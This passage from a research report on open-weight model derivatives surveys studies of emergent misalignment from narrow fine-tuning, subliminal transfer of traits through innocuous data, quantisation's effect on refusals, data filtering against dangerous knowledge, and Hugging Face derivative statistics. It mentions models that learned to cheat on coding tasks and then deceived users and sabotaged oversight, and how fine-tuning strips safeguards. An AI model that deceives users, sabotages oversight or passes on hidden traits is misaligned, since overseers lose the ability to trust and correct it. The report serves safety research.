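| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
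| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only the first two models showed the effect in both runs. Larger models tended to be more susceptible. The correlation between size and effect was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.89, based on 13 models including GPT-4o, whose size is an estimate. The type of data also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. A small model that passes the insecure-code test may therefore be vulnerable to other data.

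In most affected runs, the model learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. Stopping early avoided a statistically significant drop in alignment and kept an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. A smaller drop could still have occurred. A developer has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop.

#### Explanations

Loss of safety training may explain part of the effect, but the erosion of refusals can't be the whole explanation. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, which fits a loss of safety training, although they also had more alignment to lose. But when Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned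 as the ordinary version.

Wang's team, at OpenAI, also produced the effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. The team then looked for features, or patterns in the model's internal signals, that had become more active. Of 2.1 million features, ten controlled misalignment most strongly. One corresponded to a "toxic persona", and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better.

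On this account, the model learned in pretraining how unpleasant characters talk, and fine-tuning on narrow bad examples leads it to answer as one of them. Two later studies support this. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a small set of persona patterns during fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers with the same content reliably caused misalignment, while fine-tuning on the human-written stories did not.

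#### Doubts about the measurements

Some of the reported misalignment may have little to do with harmful training data. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers in 5.9% and 4.5% of cases after training on two sets of harmless but unusual preferences, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study after training on insecure code. Either harmless data can cause the same problem, or the usual test also picks up other changes in how a model answers.

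Domingues and colleagues designed a benchmark to separate these possibilities. It uses 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and excludes items on the subject of the training data. It also measures general ability, so that confused answers don't count as malicious. Across eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, versions trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect. Models with the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in different ways, so that rate alone is a poor guide to how a derivative will behave.

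It is also unclear how easily a developer can repair such a model. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced a similarly quick recovery largely to differences in the length of the training answers. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that after later training on harmless data, a model can seem aligned on general tests but still be misaligned on prompts that resemble the original training data. Developers should therefore test derivatives on prompts close to the training tasks as well as on general questions.

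Few companies would deliberately train a coding model to write insecure code, but reinforcement learning can accidentally reward cheating. Composer 2.5, for example, passed training tasks by using workarounds. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but those models deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

### Subliminal learning

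A derivative can also pick up traits from training data that shows no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, and had it generate unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. After removing any mention of the animal, they fine-tuned a student model on the result. The student came to prefer the same animal, and misalignment can spread in the same way.

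In Cloud's experiments, this worked between copies of the same model but not between models that had started from different random weights. A simplified calculation shows why a shared start helps. Suppose teacher and student both start from the weights θ₀, and a small change δ gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's outputs then shift by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards those outputs, with a squared-error loss and a learning rate η, its weights change by

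Δθ = ηJᵀJδ

The dot product of this change and the teacher's is δ·Δθ = η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. Along the direction of the teacher's change, the step therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it equally far away, whatever the outputs are about. This is not guaranteed for a student with different weights, because its J is different.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that subliminal learning does not strictly require the teacher and student to share a starting point. They trained many small students on number sequences and counted how many came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. The last column gives those students' median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

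| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models occurred but was usually weak, although one student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points. All these models are tiny by current standards, most with 160 million weights, and a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a tendency to deceive.

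Researchers only partly understand how the trait passes from teacher to student. Schrodi and colleagues, cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), traced most of the transfer to the few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Tang and colleagues tested whether the frequency of each number could carry the trait by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only those frequencies. This kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

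A company making a derivative is most at risk of passing on an unwanted trait when it distils from another derivative of the same base, because filtering the text may not remove the trait. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers should be at less risk, since the two have different bases. The same effect may help a developer repair a quantised copy by using the original model as its teacher. The two are nearly identical, so the copy could regain some of the original's refusals even from text that contains no harmful requests.

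### Refusals and truthfulness after quantisation

Plain rounding adds no training examples, so any change in a quantised copy's behaviour comes from rounding error. Other methods train the model while compressing it, so the new data can also change its behaviour. *Q-resafe* (2025) therefore tests quantisation with and without fine-tuning separately and measures how often each copy complies with harmful instructions.

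According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), quantisation usually makes a model somewhat less safe and less reliable at following instructions. But its effect on refusals is irregular, and it can make a model refuse more or less often. In some tests, 4-bit copies matched or exceeded the original on broader measures of trustworthiness, while more coarsely compressed copies did worse.

Rounding a model's weights could turn some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals, because it disturbs close decisions most. If a model is 99% likely to refuse a request, a small error changes little, but if it is 52% likely, the same error can change the decision. A test should therefore count changes in both directions. If, out of 1,000 harmful requests, a quantised copy answers 30 that the original refused and refuses 25 that the original answered, the refusal rate falls by only half a percentage point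 even though 55 decisions have changed.

Some of a chat model's decisions would change under any small disturbance, including random noise. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) uses matched perturbations to separate these changes from effects specific to quantisation. A fall in a truthfulness score is also hard to interpret, because the copy may have forgotten facts or may be repeating misconceptions it could still recognise as false.

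Measuring a quantised model's general quality does not replace testing its safety, as the title of *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) states. A developer that publishes its model in 4-bit form, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, can test the version that people will run, but the 1-bit and 2-bit copies that others make from it need their own tests.

### Filtering knowledge out of the pretraining data

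Since a developer cannot control later training, it may try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The team, mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. All had the same architecture and were trained on 550 billion tokens, but the data for some of them was filtered.

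The filter first searched every document for terms from a list and kept those with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. The strictest version removed all the others. A milder version used a small language model to review some of the others and kept those the model classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The team tested the models with questions on related but harmless biology. Many multiple-choice questions could be answered from clues in the options, and always choosing the longest option scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. So the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

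#### How much later training the effect withstood

The filtered models still resisted relearning the removed subjects after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about them. Safeguards added after pretraining have typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal signals on dangerous topics, and it quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Filtering also protects against accidental loss of the safeguard, which matters because most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in weapons.

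The experiment's 300 million tokens are probably more than Phind used in 2023, but less than 1% of the 50 billion that the Llemma team used for continued pretraining. The experiment therefore tests training on the scale of ordinary fine-tuning, but not larger efforts. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount. Each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which costs about $100 at $3 per GPU-hour, and anyone able to do that could afford to train for longer.

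They expect suitable data to be the greater obstacle. The harmless research collection used for their tests and its questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain. It is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

#### Limits

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the team put a relevant passage in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and information supplied in the prompt.

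Filtering also seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien's team suggests this is because a model can be rude or compliant without special knowledge, whereas a laboratory technique appears in only a small part of the training data.

The models were small, had no instruction tuning and were tested only on answering questions, not on planning or troubleshooting an experiment. Stronger attacks might have recovered more, so the results show the least that an attacker could achieve.

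### OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a derivative could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then compared the resulting model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open-weight models.

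The worst-case version was less capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it added at most a little capability in biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Testing gpt-oss after extra training addresses the weakness of tests that cover only the released version. But the estimate depends on the training methods and rival models of its time, and later developers may get more from the same weights. Wallace and colleagues also did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so their comparison understates what those models could do and makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous.

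OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half, but the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in this way. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter was meant to remove every relevant document. Half the texts on a subject may still contain most of the facts, because different texts repeat them.

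### The data removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI applied a similar idea to hacking in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. During that training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

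Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which a model gets three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
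| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57-point gain over K3. The remaining gain probably came from general skill at programming and at long tasks. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on K3, so the new filter could not remove whatever K3 had already learned about security.

Cognition's SWE-2.1 scored far higher on hacking tests than SWE-2, but this does not show that anyone restored the knowledge removed from K3.1 Pro, because Cognition trained SWE-2.1 on K3 instead. Only Moonshot has both K3.1 Pro and the unfiltered version, so only Moonshot could test this directly by giving both models the same further training and checking whether the gap between them closes.

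### Lasting protection or a short delay

Supporters of filtering can point out that, unlike refusals, it survives the training that most derivatives go through, and that an attacker must find good data as well as rent GPUs to undo it. Sceptics can reply that a determined group needs to overcome this obstacle only once and can then share the resulting weights. The group can also give the model the missing documents or choose another model. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash was already better at exploiting software than the filtered K3.1 Pro.

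The evidence favours filtering for specialised facts that are hard to find elsewhere. Filtering should prevent accidental recovery of these facts and stop many unskilled attempts, though nobody has measured how long it would delay a well-funded group. The case for filtering out hacking skills is weaker, because so much of the skill comes from the same training that makes a coding model useful. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that rarely gets a security review. The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing hacking skills of open models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

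A developer can combine the two approaches by filtering training data before pretraining and then estimating the worst case before release. If the estimate shows that outsiders could easily restore a dangerous skill, the developer can still keep the weights private.

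## What counts of models on Hugging Face show

Counts of the models on Hugging Face's Hub include failed derivatives, but give little detail about each model. Case reports mostly cover successful derivatives, and experiments test a few models chosen in advance. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measure family links, downloads, choice of base model, benchmark gains and growth over time on the Hub.

### Family trees

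Laufer and colleagues collected the Hub's records for all 1.86 million models that were public at the time. They used the base-model tags in these records to join the models into family trees.

In the Granite 3.1 family, 18 of the 146 derivatives came directly from IBM's model. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, and one had far more than the other. The other 128 derivatives, in later generations, all descend from these two, so a count of direct derivatives alone would miss them.

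Most fine-tunes on the Hub are within a few generations of the original model. The team counted 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent, and in 40,922 of them (21%) the parent was itself a fine-tune. A few families reached nearly 40 generations.

The ten largest model families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The first derivatives may appear within days, as they did for Code Llama, but most models in a large family come later.

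#### Why siblings resemble each other

Laufer's team also measured how similar related models were by comparing the words in their records for licence, languages, task and other tags. On average, two fine-tunes of the same model were more alike than a fine-tune and its parent.

If fine-tuning changed traits at random, models would resemble their parent more than their siblings. Suppose a model has ten traits and each fine-tune changes two of them at random. A fine-tune then shares eight traits with its parent but only about 6.4 with a sibling, because the two have changed mostly different ones. For siblings to be closer to each other than to the parent, they must be changing the same traits in the same way. For example, derivatives list fewer languages than their base models, and the language they keep is usually English.

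The comparison covers the models' labels, not their weights or behaviour, and some of the resemblance could come from training software that fills in the same tags for all its users. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that derivatives of one model tend to gain the same skills.

### Licences and model cards

Laufer and colleagues had licence information for 320,065 parent–child links. The licence changed in about 48,000 of them (15%). The team then put the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the direction of the changes, and in 84% of the changes the child's licence came later in that order than the parent's.

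Seven of the first eight licences in the order come from companies or restrict how people may use the model. Google's Gemma licence, which comes first, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence. When derivatives of Gemma models changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. Some models under a non-commercial licence also had derivatives under MIT, which allows anyone to sell copies.

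Licence terms generally drift looser, but 84% is not the share of changes that loosened them, because the order does not run consistently from strict to loose. MIT is ninth, ahead of the Llama 3.3 licence, and a non-commercial Creative Commons licence is among the last eight.

The team suggests that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness would produce the same pattern, since an uploader may simply pick a familiar licence from the list. In either case, many people working with later derivatives will probably never see the licence terms that the original developer relies on to limit misuse.

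Derivatives also have less documentation than their parents. Their model cards are about half as long, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters, and about 30% of derivatives have a card labelled as automatically generated. A short card matters little for a quantised copy, which can refer to the original, but it matters more for a fine-tune, whose maker may be the only person who knows what data was used.

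### Downloads and the organisations that repackage models

A family tree gives a popular derivative the same weight as one nobody has downloaded. Longpre and colleagues measured downloads instead, using Hugging Face's internal logs. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This cutoff removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the Hub but only 2.4% of the downloads.

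Paid annotators examined 2,875 models by hand to collect details that the Hub does not record reliably, such as training methods. These were all the models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in any week since June 2020, and they accounted for about half of all downloads. The table shows how the use of two techniques changed, as a share of downloads.

| Technique | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
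| Quantisation | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Adapters and similar methods | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |

The study reports fivefold growth in quantisation, comparing 2025 with all earlier years combined. From 2024 to 2025, the share roughly tripled.

Much of this supply comes from organisations that convert other people's models instead of training their own. The account lmstudio-community prepares files for LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. The account comfy does the same for ComfyUI, a program for generating images, and mlx-community converts models for Apple computers. Together the three accounts had over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The lmstudio-community account alone had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's.

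Repackaging lets far more people run a model, though it does not make the model more capable. Many users therefore run a version that the original developer did not make and may never have tested.

Developers sometimes quantise their own models. The Qwen team's page on the Hub, for instance, includes its own 8-bit copy of a Qwen4 model, so early quantised versions are not always made by outsiders.

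Most downloads are of small models. In 2025 the average downloaded model had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had 406 million, far fewer than any of the coding models discussed so far. A few very large models pull up the average. The pattern held in 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer study, models with under a billion weights had 83% of all downloads to date among models of known size, and those with over 100 billion had 1%.

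### Which models people build on

To find out which language models serve as a base for others, Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 well-known ones. They counted a derivative if it met three conditions:

- its base-model tag named one of the tracked models
- it had more than five downloads
- it was not a copy in GGUF, MLX or a similar format for running models locally

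By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The French company Mistral had led with 57% in December 2023. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026.

The 69% may be unusually high, because Alibaba released the Qwen3.5 models that same month. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's share from May 2025 onwards as 40% or more and slowly growing. They attribute an odd jump in the monthly figures in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past the five-download rule.

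All Chinese developers had 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, so DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the rest had only about one percentage point between them. People still used these companies' models heavily. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, DeepSeek's models handled 31.1% of the text processed by leading open models in January 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% within about a month of its release, without a comparable number of downloads.

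Cost probably explains most of this difference. Small Qwen models are cheap to fine-tune, while most people who want a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 pay a hosting company to run it. A low derivative count therefore does not mean that only the developer can offer the model's capabilities.

#### What leaving out GGUF copies changes

Lambert and Brand leave out GGUF and MLX files because these contain the same model in another format. Such copies are most common for small, popular models, so counting them would overstate how often people fine-tune those models. If all the quantised copies in the Granite family were in these formats, leaving them out would cut the number of direct derivatives from 18 to the five fine-tunes.

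Hugging Face's own count, which includes quantised copies, put Qwen first with about 151,000 derivatives in summer 2026. Google came second with 82,506, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research. Unsloth was the third-largest source, and its quantised copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning are often made from Qwen models.

The stricter count has a weakness too, because it leaves out some real fine-tunes. A user who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model will often name that copy as the base, and unless that copy is on the list of 1,500, the new model isn't counted. The same happens to a fine-tune of somebody else's fine-tune.

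The stricter count better shows where people are training new behaviour into models, while the broader one better shows how many versions exist for different machines. Qwen leads in both. Its growth has also been steady, with new derivatives appearing between major releases. Hugging Face counted 180 to 210 new repositories a day in the first seven months of 2026. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) reports that the total had passed 170,000 by late November. This implies at least 150 to 200 new repositories a day since the summer, depending on when Hugging Face took the two counts.

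Companies build on other developers' models too. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Many were conversions for particular hardware. NVIDIA and AMD, which make AI chips, each published over 200 new repositories in that time, more than any other company.

### How soon fine-tunes beat their base

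These counts don't measure whether derivatives are better than the models they came from. Vake, Šinik and colleagues (*Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, 2025) used Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran every submitted model through the same six tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and school mathematics. For each base model from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, they recorded every fine-tune that set a new best average score and how many days after the base model's release it appeared.

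Fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B improved on it by more than 10% within a few days. Fine-tunes of Mistral 7B and the first Llama improved on their base models by about 15%, but took longer. Fine-tuning hardly improved Microsoft's Phi models, perhaps because Microsoft had already made most of the possible gains. The team concludes that the community uses up most of the helpful approaches in about a month, after which improvements continue more slowly.

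Vake and colleagues had to rely on uploaders to name the base model, and they worked out the version by hand for some Mistral derivatives. They left out merges because they could not tell which parent model to credit. When a repository had several results, they kept the best, which tends to exaggerate the gains. The leaderboard also attracts people who want a high score, and in 2023 and 2024 some models may have been trained on data similar to its public tests.

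The speed of the first gains fits what happened with Code Llama. The one-month slowdown is harder to interpret, because a record score rises quickly and then slowly even if nobody is running out of ideas. Suppose every fine-tune of a model has the same expected score, and individual results vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best result will then, on average, exceed the expected score by:

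| Number of fine-tunes | Lead of the best one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

The first ten attempts achieve nearly half the gain that a thousand would. To allow for popularity, Vake's team divided each gain by the logarithm of the number of derivatives, but that figure falls whenever people upload more models without setting a new record. The same study found that when a popular developer releases a new model, much of the experimentation switches to it, so an older model may stop improving because few people are still working on it.

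The one-month figure also mostly reflects fine-tuning of models small enough for one or two GPUs. A developer who watched Kimi K3 for only a month after its release would have missed both of Cognition's forks, which took longer because they relied on reinforcement learning.

### A growth formula and its forecast

Few releases have large families of derivatives. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes.

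To predict a model's growth, they borrowed a formula that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers. The number of fine-tunes t months after a model's release is

c(t) = m · (exp(λ · Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. Bhandari and colleagues set m to 1. The other three numbers differ from model to model:

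- μ, the immediacy, determines how soon growth comes
- σ, the longevity, determines how long it lasts
- λ, the fitness, determines how many fine-tunes the model ends up with, since c(t) approaches e^λ − 1

With λ = 6 and μ = σ = 1, for example, a model has about 2 fine-tunes after one month, 24 after three months, 266 after a year and eventually 402.

The formula can fit the past growth of many models, but the fitted values are implausible as predictions. Among the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, the fit failed for ten, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For another ten, λ was above 10,000, which no real family could match. Even a more ordinary λ of 21.2, for the small model Qwen1.5-0.5B, implies that the model will eventually have 1.7 billion fine-tunes.

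The team also applied the formula to downloads, using the first 20 days of data for DeepSeek-R1 to predict 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of release, or by early April 2025. Lambert and Brand list 24.8 million as of 23 May 2026, more than a year later, so the forecast was too high by a factor of at least 52.

Differences in counting cannot explain a gap of that size. Lambert and Brand removed some abnormal spikes from their older data, so their total may be somewhat low. But the roughly 1,500 models in their data had 339 million downloads in total by March 2025, a quarter of what the formula predicted for R1 alone.

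The formula is exponential, so it is very sensitive to small errors in the exponent. An exponent of 17.0 gives 24.8 million, while an exponent of 21.0, about a quarter larger, gives 1.3 billion, which is more than 50 times as large. Twenty days of rapid early growth provide little information about when that growth will end.

### The first days of a 2026 release

For the large releases of 2026, companies and reporters mostly publish early counts of likes and downloads, not derivatives. Users can like a model with one click, without downloading anything. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights in late July, the model received more than 4,000 likes on the Hub in 30 minutes, which Hugging Face's chief executive called a record, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放*. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, according to 凤凰网.

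On the same day, the hosting companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks announced support for K3, and Huawei published instructions for running the model on its AI chips. The hosting companies' customers could therefore use K3 almost immediately without a GPU of their own, and without adding to the number of derivatives.

The table gives Lambert and Brand's figures for first-week downloads of several other large models. The ratio compares a model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age.

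| Model | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | Ratio at 7 days | Ratio at 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 362,000 | 4.4 million | 8.1 million | 5.93 | 7.43 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 258,000 | 2.2 million | 6.4 million | 4.22 | 5.85 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 10.4 million | 1.64 | 9.55 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 93,000 | 246,000 | 372,000 | 4.16 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25,000 | 114,000 | 648,000 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

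GLM-5.3, a more recent release, had 410,100 downloads after its first week in September 2026, by the count on Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*.

First-week downloads were a poor guide to later downloads. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.1 started with almost the same number, but after 90 days Kimi had 28 times as many. Even 90 days can be too short to judge how widely a model will be downloaded, since DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads at that point but 16 million by 23 May 2026.

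Daily counts of derivatives would better measure how fast outsiders adapt a model. The Hub records when each repository was created, and Laufer's team used those dates to draw its growth curves. Anyone could do the same for K3, starting from the hour of its release. Quantised copies would still need to be counted separately from models with further training, because they could make up almost all of the first day's total.

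### What the Hub does not record

Downloads are a weak measure of use. A company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and serve millions of customers. Cloud companies also keep their own copies, and many Chinese users download from another site, ModelScope. Meanwhile, an automatic test may download the same small model every day without anyone reading its output. Tests of the software vLLM, for instance, regularly download Meta's old OPT-125M. To limit the effect of such tests, Longpre and colleagues ignored downloads of models more than a year old in several of their analyses.

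Totals from different sources can therefore differ widely. In August 2026, Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads of its models in six months, according to Fortune. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models in February, which at the same rate would come to about 0.9 billion in six months.

The family trees depend on what uploaders declare. A derivative with an empty base-model tag counts as an original model unless a researcher traces its parentage from the weights. Errors can also separate related models, as when Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as unrelated because each is its own base model on the Hub.

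Many of the derivatives that do appear on the Hub have almost no users. By July 2026 the Hub had 2.96 million model repositories, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year. Of these, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. Large model families also don't necessarily involve language models. In Laufer's data, the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, which makes images. A total for the whole Hub is therefore a poor measure of how many people have made a model better at programming or more dangerous.

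Researchers can use usage figures to filter out the many trivial derivatives, but these figures omit derivatives that nobody uploads, including closed forks such as Composer 2.5 and SWE-2.1.

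## Measuring the lag from closed models to open weights to personal computers

Counts on the Hub start when a developer publishes a model's weights. By then, a closed model has usually had the same capability for some time. Four intervals separate the capability's first appearance in a closed model from its use on a home computer.

| Interval | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model to comparable open-weight model | Claude Fable 5.1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52 days |
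| Announcement to downloadable weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 days |
| Weights to specialised derivative | Code Llama 34B to Phind's version | 1 day |
| Weights to specialised derivative | Kimi K3 to SWE-2 | about six weeks |
| First release to a version for one consumer machine | WizardCoder 34B to a quantised copy | 12 days at most |

The figures for K3.1 Pro combine two sources. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Moonshot had announced the model on 23 October, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out and 12 days before publishing the weights.

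Adding the intervals does not necessarily give the total lag, because one team can fine-tune a model while another quantises it, and a new small model can match an old closed one without being a copy of a larger model.

### Which intervals outsiders can shorten

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produce specialised derivatives, and quantisation produces copies for home machines, but all of them need existing weights to start from. The wait for an open-weight model comparable to a closed one therefore depends on someone who can pay for pretraining and is willing to publish the weights.

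Further training by the developer can also shorten that wait. Moonshot trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, and the lag at release fell from 95 days to 64 by Raschka's measure. Distilling closed models also helps developers catch up, but nobody outside a company can distil its strongest model if the company keeps it internal.

The developer alone decides how long to wait between announcing a model and releasing its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category in its ranking for models whose weights have been promised but not yet delivered. The delay also gives evaluators a chance to test a model before its weights are released and can no longer be recalled. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested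 its hacking skills and published a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on 23 July. They could run only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

### How to read a lag off two curves

To measure a lag, a researcher plots the best score of any closed model over time, as a line that steps up with each new record. When an open-weight model comes out with a score s, the lag is

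lag = (day its weights came out) − (first day a closed model had scored s or more)

Raschka measured the lag from closed models to open weights using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5 scored lower in June, and Fable 5.1 reached 337 on 1 September, 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

After an open model is released, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models and was 93 days behind. Measuring on release day therefore gives the smallest lag for each open model. For example, if a new leading open model comes out every 90 days and each is 60 days behind on release, the lag climbs from 60 days to 150 before each new release and averages 105.

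The gap in points is a separate measure. In June 2026, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, while the best closed model scored 60. GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026).

The lag can shorten without open models coming closer in ability. Mozilla used data from METR, an independent evaluator, on the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate. It found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models were about 4.4 months behind. Closed models could therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If the length for closed models began doubling every 2.75 months and the ratio stayed at 1.74, the lag would halve to 2.2 months.

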